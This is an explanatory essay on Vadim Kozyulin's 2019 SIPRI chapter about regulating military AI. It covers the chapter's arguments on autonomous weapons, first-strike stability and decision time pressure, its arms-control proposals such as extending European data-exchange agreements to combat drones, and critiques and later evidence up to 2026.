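# Vadim Kozyulin's chapter on military AI in SIPRI's volumes on strategic stability

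## What did Vadim Kozyulin write for SIPRI, and in which volume?

"Regulatory frameworks for military artificial intelligence" is an eight-page chapter by Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian specialist in arms control. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published it in October 2019 in a book on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. Kozyulin argues that military AI endangers international security because it may kill without human control, make a disarming attack on a rival more feasible, and leave commanders too little time to think. He wants states to adopt international rules in response. Because he thinks a ban on autonomous weapons is a distant prospect, he puts more emphasis on political declarations, codes of conduct and the exchange of information about weapons.

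Kozyulin wrote chapter 11, pages 78 to 85, of Volume II of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), subtitled *East Asian Perspectives* and edited by Lora Saalman. The chapter is easy to cite wrongly because SIPRI gave three regional books the same main title, and only the volume number and subtitle distinguish them. Kozyulin is not among the 14 contributors listed on SIPRI's web page for Volume I, *Euro-Atlantic Perspectives*, which Vincent Boulanin (2019) edited. Volume I does contain a chapter on Russia, "Autonomy in Russian nuclear forces", but Petr Topychkanov, a Russian researcher on SIPRI's staff, wrote it. That chapter is number 8 in the book and number 7 on the web page, which doesn't count the introduction.

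### The project behind the volumes

The books came out of a research project that Boulanin and Saalman led with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. SIPRI described the grant as one of eight that Carnegie made for work on emerging threats in nuclear security. Carnegie dates the 30-month grant to 7 September 2017.

The project's two questions were whether, and to what extent, machine learning and autonomy would become the focus of an arms race among nuclear-armed states, and how that would affect strategic stability and nuclear risk within and between regions. The organisers suspected that the answers would differ by region, so they held separate workshops in Stockholm (May 2018), Beijing (September 2018) and Colombo (February 2019), each of which led to a volume of essays. The Euro-Atlantic volume appeared in May 2019 and the East Asian one that October. Topychkanov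 edited the third and last volume, on South Asia.

SIPRI's own researchers then drew the work together in a final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, in June 2020. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) judged it too early to determine the net effect of AI. They found it hard to imagine that the technology alone would trigger the use of nuclear weapons, and thought that political tension, poor communication and badly signalled intentions would matter at least as much. They also warned that AI can do harm before anyone deploys it, because a state that merely believes a rival's investment will one day threaten its ability to retaliate may take destabilising steps at once. Kozyulin did not co-write that report, and his chapter carries a note that the views in it are his own, so neither text should be cited for the views in the other.

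### A Russian author in an East Asian book

Kozyulin's chapter is in Volume II because of where the discussion took place. On 6–7 September 2018, SIPRI and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute in Beijing, brought together more than 35 academic, diplomatic, legal, military and technical experts, including Russians. Saalman explains that the essays are mostly developed versions of presentations at that workshop. Her volume has 13 authors: five Chinese, three South Korean, two Japanese, two Russian and one American, Saalman herself.

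The volume treats China, Russia and the United States as the states that lead in applying AI to nuclear forces, and Saalman finds that Chinese and Russian experts share a particular fear of a "false negative", in which their warning systems fail to detect a disarming attack. Kozyulin, however, takes most of his examples from American programmes and discusses East Asia mainly as a place that might copy European arms control measures.

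According to the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), participants at the Beijing meeting agreed that nuclear powers would soon use the new technologies to modernise their strategic weapons. The RIAC account also notes that AI in early-warning systems could give a military command extra time to decide on retaliation. Kozyulin's chapter focuses on the opposite possibility, that faster machines will leave people less time. He calls this "strategic time pressure", a term Saalman also uses on the first page of the introduction to describe the whole region.

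Two Russians wrote chapters for the book. Vasily Kashin, an expert on China's military industry, wrote chapter 7, "Artificial intelligence and military advances in Russia", in the part on technologies. Kozyulin wrote about regulation in the part on arms control. This only partly explains why his chapter names no Russian weapon programme, since he does survey the drones of the United States and China and lists Britain, Israel, Turkey, Iran and Japan as leading manufacturers. The chapters around his do discuss Russian weapons. In the next chapter, the South Korean nuclear engineers Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun call for a ban on nuclear-powered autonomous nuclear weapons, and both of their cases are Russian.

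Kozyulin also joined Saalman, Hwang and the Japanese diplomat Nishida Michiru on the panel when SIPRI and the Swedish embassy launched Volume II in Seoul on 24 February 2020. The panellists discussed military AI in Russia, China, North Korea and the United States, and made recommendations for arms control ahead of that year's planned review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Kozyulin and his institutions

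Kozyulin worked in diplomacy and the arms trade before he turned to military AI. He graduated in 1990 from MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains many of Russia's diplomats, and served in the Soviet and then the Russian Foreign Ministry. According to the biographical note in Saalman's volume, he later worked in journalism and represented Kazspetsexport, a Kazakh arms-trading company, in Russia. From 2000 to 2002 he studied the management of "military-technical cooperation", the usual Russian term for arms sales and joint weapons projects.

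The selection of his publications in PIR Center's *Vadim Kozyulin celebrates his 61st birthday* (2026) includes a 2010 article on the weaknesses of Russia's defence industry, several pieces on Afghanistan, and a 2016 study of military robotics in the United States, China and Russia, subtitled "Start of Undeclared Competition". So he had been writing about military robots for at least three years when the SIPRI chapter appeared.

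In 2019 Kozyulin worked mainly at PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on international security, where he directed one project on Asian security and another on emerging technologies and global security. He was also a professor of the Academy of Military Science. According to PIR Center's *Kozyulin, Vadim B*, he was on its staff from 1994 to 2021. He has been a consultant since then and remains on the executive board. By January 2026 he was chief researcher at a centre within the Diplomatic Academy in Moscow.

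Kozyulin's clearest tie to the Russian state is through the Diplomatic Academy, which belongs to the Foreign Ministry according to the full name given in PIR Center's biographies. (A PIR Center (2026) report on a seminar that April attaches the academy to MGIMO instead.) He also sits on an expert council on international humanitarian law at the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. PIR Center's own relation to the state is harder to judge. It holds seminars jointly with MGIMO, and one of its board members, Lubov Soldatkina, serves on a committee of Russia's State Council. These links show access to official circles, but not that officials direct its research. Kozyulin's biographies don't describe how the Academy of Military Science is related to the armed forces, and his professorship there is weak evidence either way.

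PIR Center's *Vadim Kozyulin* also lists him as a member of the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a participant in the Dartmouth dialogue between Russians and Americans, and an expert for a round table on AI at the UN's disarmament research institute. When he wrote his chapter in 2019, he was a well-connected think-tank expert, and the chapter is not a statement of Russian policy. His later work comes from inside a state institution, which is a reason to read it with more caution. In April 2026, he told the PIR Center seminar that a ban on lethal autonomous systems was impossible and that responsibility for killing with them "lies solely with humans".

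### The terms the chapter takes for granted

Kozyulin writes for people who already know the terms of nuclear strategy. A *first strike* is an opening nuclear attack, and strategists call it disarming if it destroys the victim's means of retaliation. A *second strike* is the retaliation. Missiles that move about on trucks or submarines are harder to find than missiles in fixed silos, so they are more likely to survive a first strike. An enemy who knows this has good reason not to attack. Li Xiang, a Chinese engineer who wrote the second chapter of Saalman's volume, fears that the United States could use AI to work out the routes and launch sites of China's mobile missiles, removing the uncertainty that protects them.

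*Strategic stability* has many definitions. The definition in the SIPRI volumes comes from "The myth of strategic stability", a 2012 article by the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig. It says that stability exists when countries are confident that their adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent. Boulanin adds that the threat to the deterrent may be nuclear, conventional, cyber or of some other kind. Because stability depends on confidence, it would suffer if Chinese leaders came to believe that American software could track their missiles, even if the software did not work.

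Kozyulin uses an older definition of strategic stability, from a 1990 joint statement by the Soviet Union and the United States, which defines it as a relationship between two powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first. The two definitions usually agree, since a country that doubts its weapons would survive an attack is tempted to fire them early. But the 1990 definition fits two rivals, and strategic stability in East Asia involves more than two nuclear powers.

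*Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, or LAWS, select and attack targets without further human action. For example, a drone is a LAWS if it patrols a road, identifies a vehicle as an enemy tank and fires on it without anyone approving the shot. A drone whose operator watches the video and picks the target is not a LAWS, even if it flies itself.

*C4ISR* stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, the functions a military uses to gather information, make decisions and give orders. For example, a satellite photographs a missile launcher, an analyst marks it on a map, a headquarters decides what to do, and an order goes out to an aircraft. AI can be used at any of these steps without being used in a weapon, and much of Kozyulin's concern is with this less visible use.

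The last distinction is between automation and AI. A traditional automated system follows if-then rules that people wrote in advance, so an engineer who knows the rules can predict what it will do. In Boulanin's volume, Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gives the Soviet Dead Hand system as a Cold War example. It involved no machine learning, but under certain conditions it would have launched nuclear missiles without a human in the loop. Topychkanov, in the same book, maintains that Soviet and Russian automation never replaced the human.

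In machine learning, the branch of AI that most concerned SIPRI, engineers give a computer many labelled examples and let it find statistical patterns in them. This helps with tasks that are hard to describe mathematically, such as telling a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog. Stoutland suggests that the same method could help an early-warning radar tell missiles from aeroplanes and birds, with fewer false alarms. But nobody can fully trace how such a system reaches its result or predict how it will handle something unlike its training examples. Boulanin cites research in which software mistook a lion for a car after changes to the image that were too small for the human eye to notice.

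The distinction is less clear in practice. Boulanin counts many programs with hand-written rules as AI, and his contributors disagree about where "automated" ends and "autonomous" begins. A machine can also act without human input and learn nothing; Dead Hand is an example. In his volume, "AI" refers to the narrow systems of 2019, each built for a particular task. Boulanin considered general-purpose AI science fiction for the foreseeable future. Models that handle many kinds of task have since come into wide use, so that forecast is now more out of date than the definitions.

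## How does the chapter say military AI could weaken strategic stability?

Kozyulin divides the military threats from AI into three groups. The first is that lethal autonomous weapon systems will choose their targets by unknown algorithms, without meaningful human control. He reports that others, mainly analysts, lawyers and human rights organisations, believe such weapons would violate international humanitarian law and leave nobody accountable for unlawful killings. The second concerns nuclear deterrence. States could put AI into missile defences, cyberattack tools, jamming equipment, hypersonic weapons and space weapons, and one of them might gain military dominance or even the means for a disarming first strike. The third is strategic time pressure. Machines analyse data so quickly that armed forces give them more and more of the work, and people end up making decisions too fast.

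Only the second and third groups directly concern nuclear war. A robot unlawfully killing a civilian is serious, but it gives neither the United States nor Russia a reason to launch a nuclear first strike.

### From joystick to start button

Kozyulin expects armed forces to delegate to machines in three stages, which he takes from an article by James Hennig, Peter Schwartz and Kathryn Bailey in the US Army magazine Army AL&T (2017). Suppose a drone has to patrol a supply depot. Under *command by directive*, a soldier steers it with a joystick or tells the software what to do at every step. Under *command by plan*, the soldier marks waypoints on a map and the software works out how to reach them, for instance by flying around a radio mast. Under *command by intent*, the soldier gives only the objective, to patrol and secure the depot, and the software decides the route, the timing and whatever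 else it must do before it can report the depot secure. Even then, the drone is a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) only if its owners also let it fire by itself.

According to Hennig and colleagues, an army would want to move up this scale because command by directive puts the greatest mental burden on the commander and makes decisions very slow, while command by intent allows fast decisions at the point of action. But they insist that AI will support people, not replace them, and that the commander will make the final decision. Kozyulin uses their scale but leaves out this assurance, and adds his own forecast that AI programs are destined to augment "and to even replace" humans.

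Kozyulin links military AI to nuclear danger through C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). Sensors on land, in the air and in space collect more data than people can read, so software sorts it and sends each recipient, from pilots to platoon leaders, only the useful part. Kozyulin gives the example of Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme whose data he expected to pass through neural networks and reach commanders at every level in real time. People who rely on such a system see the war as the software has filtered it. Armed forces then connect the programs that analyse data to programs that propose actions, leaving the people in the chain with few options and little time to approve them. Once swarms of unmanned vehicles move too fast for people to follow, people stop directing individual actions.

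Kozyulin compares this with the stock exchange, where people set priorities and trading programs make thousands of transactions a day on their own. He then imagines a control board on which a commander sees several scenarios compiled by AI. The commander picks one and presses start, and other AI programs carry it out.

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, takes the same comparison further in the United Nations' 2019 collection of workshop papers, *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms helped to wipe nearly 10 per cent off the US stock market in minutes. Two years later, a runaway program cost the trading firm Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes. Exchanges now use circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, and more than 1,200 of them tripped on a single day in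 2015, but no comparable authority can pause a war. These examples would have strengthened Kozyulin's case, because his own version of the comparison shows only that people gave up detailed control, which is not necessarily harmful.

His other American example, COMPASS, fits the argument badly. DARPA (2018), the Pentagon's research agency, announced it as software to clarify an enemy's intentions in the "gray zone" between peace and conventional war by gauging their responses to various stimuli. Kozyulin presents it as an example of AI taking on threat assessment because time is short. But DARPA described gray-zone conflict as slower than conventional war, so the people who deal with it should have more time to think.

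DARPA's *Collection and Monitoring via Planning for Active Situational Scenarios* says COMPASS was meant to give headquarters staff better analysis and decision support. The programme is now complete. SpaceWar's *DARPA Demonstrates Competition Tool at Combatant Command* reports that when officers at a regional command tried the software for three days, it displayed the evidence behind each of its hypotheses. That is a favourable account of a demonstration, but the software it describes is far from a start button. The stimuli COMPASS uses may be a better reason to worry, since a nuclear-armed rival can't always tell a probe from the beginning of an attack.

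### The first-strike argument

Kozyulin starts the nuclear part of his case with the joint statement that the Soviet Union and the United States issued on 1 June 1990. He treats it as a definition of strategic stability, but the text, in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), is a list of aims for future arms talks. The two governments wanted agreements that would make weapons more likely to survive an attack, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike and establish an "appropriate relationship" between offensive and defensive arms. They also wanted fewer warheads on each missile or bomber. A missile with ten warheads is an attractive target because a single attacking warhead might destroy all ten.

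Kozyulin adds that the negotiators discussed two forms of stability. *Crisis stability* means that even in a crisis neither side has a serious opportunity or incentive to strike first. *Arms race stability* depends on whether the two sides have incentives to build up their strategic forces. Both terms are common in the field, but neither appears in the statement, so the source to cite for them is Kozyulin. He does not mention a passage that would have helped his argument, in which the two governments named an "unexpected technological breakthrough" as a possible cause of nuclear war, alongside accident and miscalculation.

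His argument needs four premises, although he doesn't set them out like this:

1. Nuclear rivals are stable as long as each expects the other to be able to retaliate.
2. A state could escape retaliation by destroying its enemy's weapons or command system before launch and intercepting whatever survives.
3. AI makes weapons and sensors better at these tasks.
4. The improvement is large enough for a state to strike first and avoid retaliation, or for its rival to believe that it could.

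If all four are true, both sides have a reason to shoot first. The stronger side may hope to win, and the weaker side may fear losing its missiles on the ground.

Kozyulin writes that military AI can undermine stability "as long as it increases first-strike capacity" and also helps the attacker to escape a counter-attack. Many military uses of AI don't meet this condition, such as software that schedules truck repairs. AI that helps a submarine to hide would strengthen stability, because it protects the ability to retaliate.

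The first two premises are ordinary deterrence theory. The dispute is over the third and especially the fourth. To support the fourth, Kozyulin lists mostly American weapons but does not estimate how many Russian or Chinese missiles would survive an attack. Jennifer Spindel, the political scientist who introduced the United Nations papers, thinks that the mere perception of such a capability is destabilising. If she is right, the fourth premise is easier to satisfy but harder to test, because it depends on what military planners privately believe.

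### What AI adds to the American weapons

For several weapons on the list, Kozyulin doesn't explain what AI contributes. He is sometimes clearer in "Militarization of AI", a July 2019 paper on Russia in the same UN collection. The table draws on both texts, but the judgements about each weapon in the last column are not Kozyulin's.

| Example | The danger, according to Kozyulin | What AI would add | Would it worry Russia without AI? |
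|---|---|---|---|
| B61-12, a precise, low-yield nuclear bomb | Nuclear weapons become usable for tactical missions | Better targeting and coordination | Yes, because of its precision and low yield |
| X-37B, an unmanned, reusable spaceplane | A new model of confrontation in space | He doesn't specify | Yes, because rivals don't know its purpose |
| Hypersonic vehicles | They penetrate defences and lower the threshold for nuclear war | He doesn't specify | Yes, because of their speed |
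| Linked missile-defence sensors | Better interception of ballistic missiles | Software that connects sensors with the command network | Yes, though AI could make the problem worse |
| Left-of-launch attacks | Cyber or electronic attacks disable missiles before launch | He doesn't specify | Yes |
| Drone swarms | Cheap drones map and destroy command and defence systems | Coordination without an operator | Much less |

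So AI is essential to only one of the six. Missile defence is the borderline case, and Kozyulin's description of it in the SIPRI chapter is confusing. He writes that the United States demonstrated new "strike capabilities of ballistic missiles" by linking its tracking satellites to a command network. In the Russia paper he refers to new possibilities for intercepting ballistic missiles, which makes more sense. Interception matters to the second half of his condition, because an attacker has to stop only the missiles that survived the first strike. But Moscow and Washington put missile defences on the agenda in 1990, long before anyone proposed to run them with machine learning.

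The B61-12 and the hypersonic vehicles belong to a different argument from the one about a disarming strike. Kozyulin thinks, perhaps rightly, that nuclear weapons are taking on tactical roles while non-nuclear weapons take on strategic ones, making the line between nuclear and non-nuclear war less clear.

Kozyulin's best example is in his Russia paper, not the SIPRI chapter. He suggests there that fleets of unmanned vessels like the US Navy's prototype, Sea Hunter, could find and follow submarines, making the oceans more transparent. If submarines could no longer hide, the fourth premise would seem much more plausible, and AI would be a major reason they couldn't.

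Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer make a more careful version of the first-strike argument in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, which SIPRI published in June 2025. They expect greater autonomy to improve "counterforce" weapons, which can attack an enemy's military forces, including its nuclear ones. Their list of worrying technologies is similar to Kozyulin's and includes missile defence, cyber, anti-satellite and long-range precision weapons, but they argue that AI will worsen the destabilising effects of these technologies rather than create them. This claim is easier to defend because AI contributes little to most of the weapons in the table.

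Chernavskikh and Palayer also doubt the fourth premise for large arsenals. An attacker would still need very large forces to destroy silo fields, submarines and several airbases, so they expect large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure. The smaller forces of countries such as India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. This is a problem for Kozyulin's argument, because he bases his standard of stability on the two countries with the least to fear. The argument is probably stronger for parts of Asia, where he barely applies it. For example, Chernavskikh and Palayer think concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

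The war in Ukraine offers a partial test of the chapter's argument. Chernavskikh and Palayer report that Ukraine used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar, and that Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. So drones can reach nuclear forces, and Russia takes them seriously. But Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and bombers are only part of its nuclear arsenal.

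Kozyulin's condition may also be too narrow. Nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, launchers and command systems. According to the SIPRI analysis, a state might use AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that serves both, and the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. This could happen even if neither side were able to carry out a disarming strike.

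### Does faster analysis leave leaders less time?

A simple calculation makes trouble for the idea of strategic time pressure. When missiles are on their way, leaders have whatever time remains after their own side has worked out what is happening:

decision time = warning time − time to detect, analyse and report

The numbers below are illustrative, except for the eight-minute flight, which is Spindel's figure for how quickly a nuclear missile might reach its target. For simplicity, the missile's whole flight counts as warning time.

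| | Detection, analysis and reporting take 10 minutes | AI cuts this to 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Missile arrives in 30 minutes | 20 minutes to decide | 26 minutes to decide |
| Missile arrives in 8 minutes | No time; the report comes 2 minutes too late | 4 minutes to decide |

In each row, a country gains six minutes from its own faster analysis. It loses 22 minutes when the missile arrives sooner, which may happen only because the enemy launched it from closer. Based on these numbers, a country that faces missiles arriving in eight minutes should want AI in its early-warning system.

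Spindel similarly suggests in the United Nations collection that AI could relieve some of the pressure to act immediately. She counts Kozyulin among the authors who see promise in the idea. In his own paper, however, Kozyulin warns that letting AI assess and respond to threats would increase the risk of unintended conflict.

Scharre is more guarded than Spindel's summary implies. He thinks accurate warning of surprise attacks could be stabilising, because a state that knew it couldn't achieve surprise might not try. But surprise attacks are too rare to provide enough training data. In the 1980s, the Soviet intelligence programme Operation RYaN looked for signs of an American nuclear attack by monitoring things such as blood bank stocks and the activities of national leaders. A modern system could follow many more indicators and still have no reliable way to learn which ones matter.

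Kozyulin doesn't discuss this objection in the SIPRI chapter, but one could answer it with parts of his argument. He worries about a lack of understanding between people and machines as well as a lack of time. If leaders need eight minutes to check a warning from a system they can't interpret, the check uses up the six minutes that AI saved. If they skip the check, they may trust a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly judged that a satellite report of five American missiles was a malfunction; the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Scharre fears that operators of more complex and opaque systems would trust them too much. This has some precedent, since the people supervising the US Patriot air-defence system in 2003 failed to stop it from shooting down friendly aircraft.

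Military AI could also weaken stability through competition. Kozyulin claims that time pressure leads to outsourcing to AI, and soon afterwards that outsourcing leads to time pressure. This would be circular for a single country, but it describes a plausible spiral between rivals, which Scharre calls an arms race in speed. One side automates so that it can plan and attack faster, the other gets less warning and automates in turn, and both may end up with less time than they had at the start. Kozyulin also suggests in the Russia paper that the transfer of threat assessment to machines may be "a purely technical unwitting one", meaning that officials could install one useful upgrade after another without deciding how much judgement to give up.

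The 2025 SIPRI analysis most supports the point about understanding. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that decision-support systems affect nuclear risk mainly by undermining the conditions for human judgement, and less by removing people altogether. Even when a system only describes a situation, the wording or format of its output can push a leader towards escalation. They expect AI to do well at predicting where a ballistic missile will land and badly at predicting an enemy's intentions, which DARPA wanted COMPASS to clarify.

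They do agree with Kozyulin that AI could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. The danger is greatest for countries that keep nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes of a warning, as Russia and the United States do even though their arsenals are the hardest to disarm. China and India typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so a hasty decision would take longer to carry out.

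The objection shows that faster analysis doesn't by itself shorten decision time. Kozyulin's worry is still reasonable where both sides are speeding up, or where people can't check the machine's output.

### Evidence from the war on Iran

The control board in Kozyulin's chapter was hypothetical in 2019. By 2026 the United States was using AI decision support on a very large scale. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026) reports that the US-Israeli campaign against Iran struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, using the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform powered by Palantir's software. The first day averaged about one target every 86 seconds, though individual decisions could take longer because teams could work in parallel and planners could prepare targets in advance. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems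 had largely done what their programmers intended, but that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up.

One of the strikes on 28 February 2026 hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that the military had not updated its intelligence record after the site changed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's count of 157 deaths and a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry when he spoke in October, so the role of AI was still unresolved.

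If the Bloomberg report is right, Minab resembles the scene at Kozyulin's control board in that a person approved a machine's proposal without catching the mistake. An old record could have misled a human analyst too, but at this pace someone is less likely to check it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

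The war is weaker evidence for the nuclear part of his argument. The United States and Israel began the campaign and could set its pace, so the hurry came at least partly from their own wish to strike quickly rather than from incoming missiles. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. No war has yet tested whether the leaders of a nuclear power would defer to a machine in the same way during an attack on their own country.

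## What rules does the chapter propose, and could they work?

Kozyulin wants states to agree on what autonomous weapons may do, and he lists several forms the agreement could take, from a political declaration to a ban. He also wants states to tell each other how many of these weapons they have. For this, he would add combat drones to two older European agreements on tanks, aircraft and other major weapons.

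### From a declaration to a ban

Kozyulin begins his discussion of conduct with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. In December 2016 its members set up a group of governmental experts to recommend options on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Two years later the group adopted some possible guiding principles, including that states should operate such weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Kozyulin then considers what states could add.

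The least demanding option is a political declaration, in which governments state what they intend to do without taking on legal duties. Kozyulin thinks this may be the easiest option to achieve because it prepares for verification and binding obligations later. That makes a declaration useful, but it doesn't explain why one would be easy to achieve. A likelier explanation is that governments can sign one without giving up weapons or accepting inspections.

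His next option is a "politically binding agreement", meaning a formal document without legal force. He doesn't explain how it would differ from a declaration, but presumably it would contain more detailed commitments. A code of conduct would be more detailed still, listing which activities are allowed and which are not. For example, it might allow a ship's automatic guns to fire at incoming missiles but forbid using a drone to search a city for people to attack.

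Kozyulin thinks the world has too little experience with LAWS to write good-practice guidelines from scratch, so he suggests borrowing from national documents. He names Britain's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft and the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Unfortunately, the two documents define autonomous weapons differently. The American definition is close to the usual one for LAWS, but the British doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A drone that hunts for tanks by itself would meet the American definition but probably not the British one.

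The American directive is also more permissive than its place on a list of controls suggests. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and has senior officials review certain autonomous weapons, but it does not prohibit them. The Defense Department kept this approach when it revised the directive in January 2023. Because the directive is national policy, the US government can change it without anyone else's consent.

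Kozyulin's other model is the Tallinn Manual, in which a group of legal experts set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. A similar manual on LAWS could be useful to military lawyers, although it would not bind any state. He praises the Tallinn Manual's academic and legal rigour and mentions the "political split" it caused. A NATO-accredited centre in Estonia invited the experts to write it, which makes it a slightly surprising choice for a Russian author.

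The strongest option is a pre-emptive ban under the CCW on developing, testing, transferring, deploying or using LAWS. Kozyulin considers this distant because it would need "complex organizational and technological solutions". The CCW also decides by consensus, so any member can block a ban, but he does not mention this political obstacle here.

### Adding drones to the European agreements

Kozyulin's most practical proposals, in his conclusions, build on the Vienna Document 2011, a set of confidence-building measures adopted by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE's 57 member states promise to exchange data every year on their major weapons, including the number of each type and plans for deploying them. Kozyulin would add remotely operated or autonomous combat aircraft to Annex III, alongside crewed combat aircraft and helicopters. He also thinks the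 document's airbase visits, demonstrations of new weapons, and notification and observation of military activities could be relevant to LAWS.

Kozyulin's wording for Annex III is sensible because it would make states declare both remotely operated and autonomous aircraft, so nobody would have to decide which is which. A government couldn't leave a drone off its list by insisting that a human operator still chooses the targets.

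The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) required data exchange and also limited weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each of the two Cold War alliances could have up to 20,000 battle tanks and 6,800 combat aircraft there, and the treaty also capped armoured combat vehicles, artillery and attack helicopters. Kozyulin would add cruise and hypersonic missiles, unmanned combat aircraft and autonomous ground combat vehicles, each with its own limits and transparency measures, but he doesn't suggest any numbers. The last category again raises the problem of definition, since a remotely driven tank and an autonomous one may look the same.

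He suggests that East Asia could adopt versions of both agreements. This would be difficult because the CFE negotiators had two alliances to balance, while in East Asia it isn't clear whose drones should be balanced against whose. Saalman writes that countries there often see themselves as disadvantaged in AI, nuclear and conventional technology. A government that thinks it is behind has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind. There is also no obvious forum for negotiations. Chinese participants at SIPRI's workshops proposed the BRICS group or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, but Americans doubted that either could overcome the politics of rival blocs.

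### What inspectors would learn from 40 drones

If a state declares 40 unmanned combat aircraft at one base and foreign inspectors count 40, they can confirm that the declaration is accurate, but they still can't answer the most important questions about autonomy.

| Question | Can the inspectors answer it? |
|---|---|
| How many aircraft are at the base? | Yes, on the day of the visit |
| What type are they? | Yes, if the state has shown them the type before |
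| Are there more elsewhere? | Only with visits to other bases or good satellite coverage |
| Does a person choose each target? | Not by looking at the aircraft |
| Will a person still choose next month? | No, because engineers can install new software after the visit |

The Japanese diplomat Nishida Michiru raises the problem in the last row in his chapter of Saalman's volume. He thinks arms control generally needs a real benefit to strategic stability, a clear definition of the controlled weapon, a way to verify compliance, and as little overlap as possible with civilian or other permitted uses. A limit on unmanned combat aircraft would be fairly easy to define and verify, but a limit on *autonomous* aircraft would be hard to define and verify because the difference may lie entirely in software that the owner can replace before and after an inspection. Paul Scharre similarly points out that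 rivals cannot observe software as they can ships or missiles.

The best reply on Kozyulin's behalf is that he treats AI mainly as an improvement to known weapons, so limits on those weapons would still have some effect. Nishida's history of nuclear arms control supports this reply. Negotiators first limited missiles and launchers because these were easier to verify than warheads, and specific procedures for inspecting warheads came only with the New START treaty of 2010. Inspectors could likewise count drones as a proxy for their software, which nobody can see.

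How much a cap on the number of drones restricts a state depends on what else limits their use. If the state in the example has only ten crews, and each crew can control one aircraft at a time, it can use ten of its 40 drones at once. A software update that removes the need for crews would let it use all 40. Inspectors would still count 40 drones, although the number the state could use at once had quadrupled. But a ceiling of 40 would still stop the state from sending 400.

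Kozyulin's approach works best for large aircraft, where AI adds least. He reports that the United States had tens of thousands of unmanned vehicles in 2019, but only several hundred were unmanned combat aircraft. Several hundred aircraft at known bases can be counted, unlike thousands of small drones in shipping containers. Yet swarms of cheap drones are the weapon on his list for which AI matters most.

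A rule about behaviour might avoid some of these difficulties. Nishida discusses an agreement not to deploy autonomous weapons that could be used for a disarming strike within a certain distance of a rival's mobile missile launchers. If the agreement covered all combat drones, observers could check where the aircraft were without knowing what software they carried. But the state with the launchers might have to reveal roughly where they are, and it relies on secrecy to protect them.

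Kozyulin's own technical suggestion is blockchain, a shared record that many parties hold copies of, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. He thinks it could help to catalogue robots and provide "reliable technical control" over their use in exercises and in combat. Other parties could use a blockchain to detect that a state had changed its account of a drone strike, but not to check whether the original account was true. Kozyulin also doesn't explain who would make the entries or why an army would share them during a war.

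Kozyulin is more persuasive when he points to satellites, electronic intelligence and even social networks as sources of warning. Arie Koichi, a Japanese army officer and researcher who also contributed to the volume, thinks AI-enhanced surveillance could help monitor compliance with nuclear agreements. He adds that the states involved would have to share the information and disclose data about their own forces, which requires more trust than they have.

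### Rules for nuclear forces

These measures do little about strategic time pressure. Software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets cannot be counted the way aircraft can, and a code of conduct for LAWS would not cover a program that only advises a commander. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, so it is not an obvious place to regulate nuclear command systems.

Nishida addresses nuclear forces more directly. He suggests that nuclear-armed states could adopt a principle of meaningful human control, perhaps in a non-binding document. He admits it is unclear how anyone would verify this, and proposes that the states regularly visit one another's facilities. Visitors wouldn't need the certainty that inspectors need, and the visits might build confidence over the years, although he worries that the technology is advancing faster than confidence can grow. He also doubts hotlines would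 help much, since leaders may have no time to talk.

If Chernavskikh and Palayer's 2025 analysis for SIPRI is right about the danger to human judgement, a promise of human control would be too narrow even if it were kept. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still be misled by a machine's summary. Effective rules would have to cover what decision-support systems show leaders, how staff test those systems, and which conventional systems could threaten nuclear forces. Kozyulin's proposals cover only part of the third area.

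### The European agreements in late 2026

Kozyulin knew in 2019 that the international climate was unfavourable and made his proposals conditional on an improvement, but the climate has since become much worse. Russia completed its withdrawal from the CFE Treaty on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members that belonged to the treaty suspended it in response, so there is no working CFE system to which anyone could add drones.

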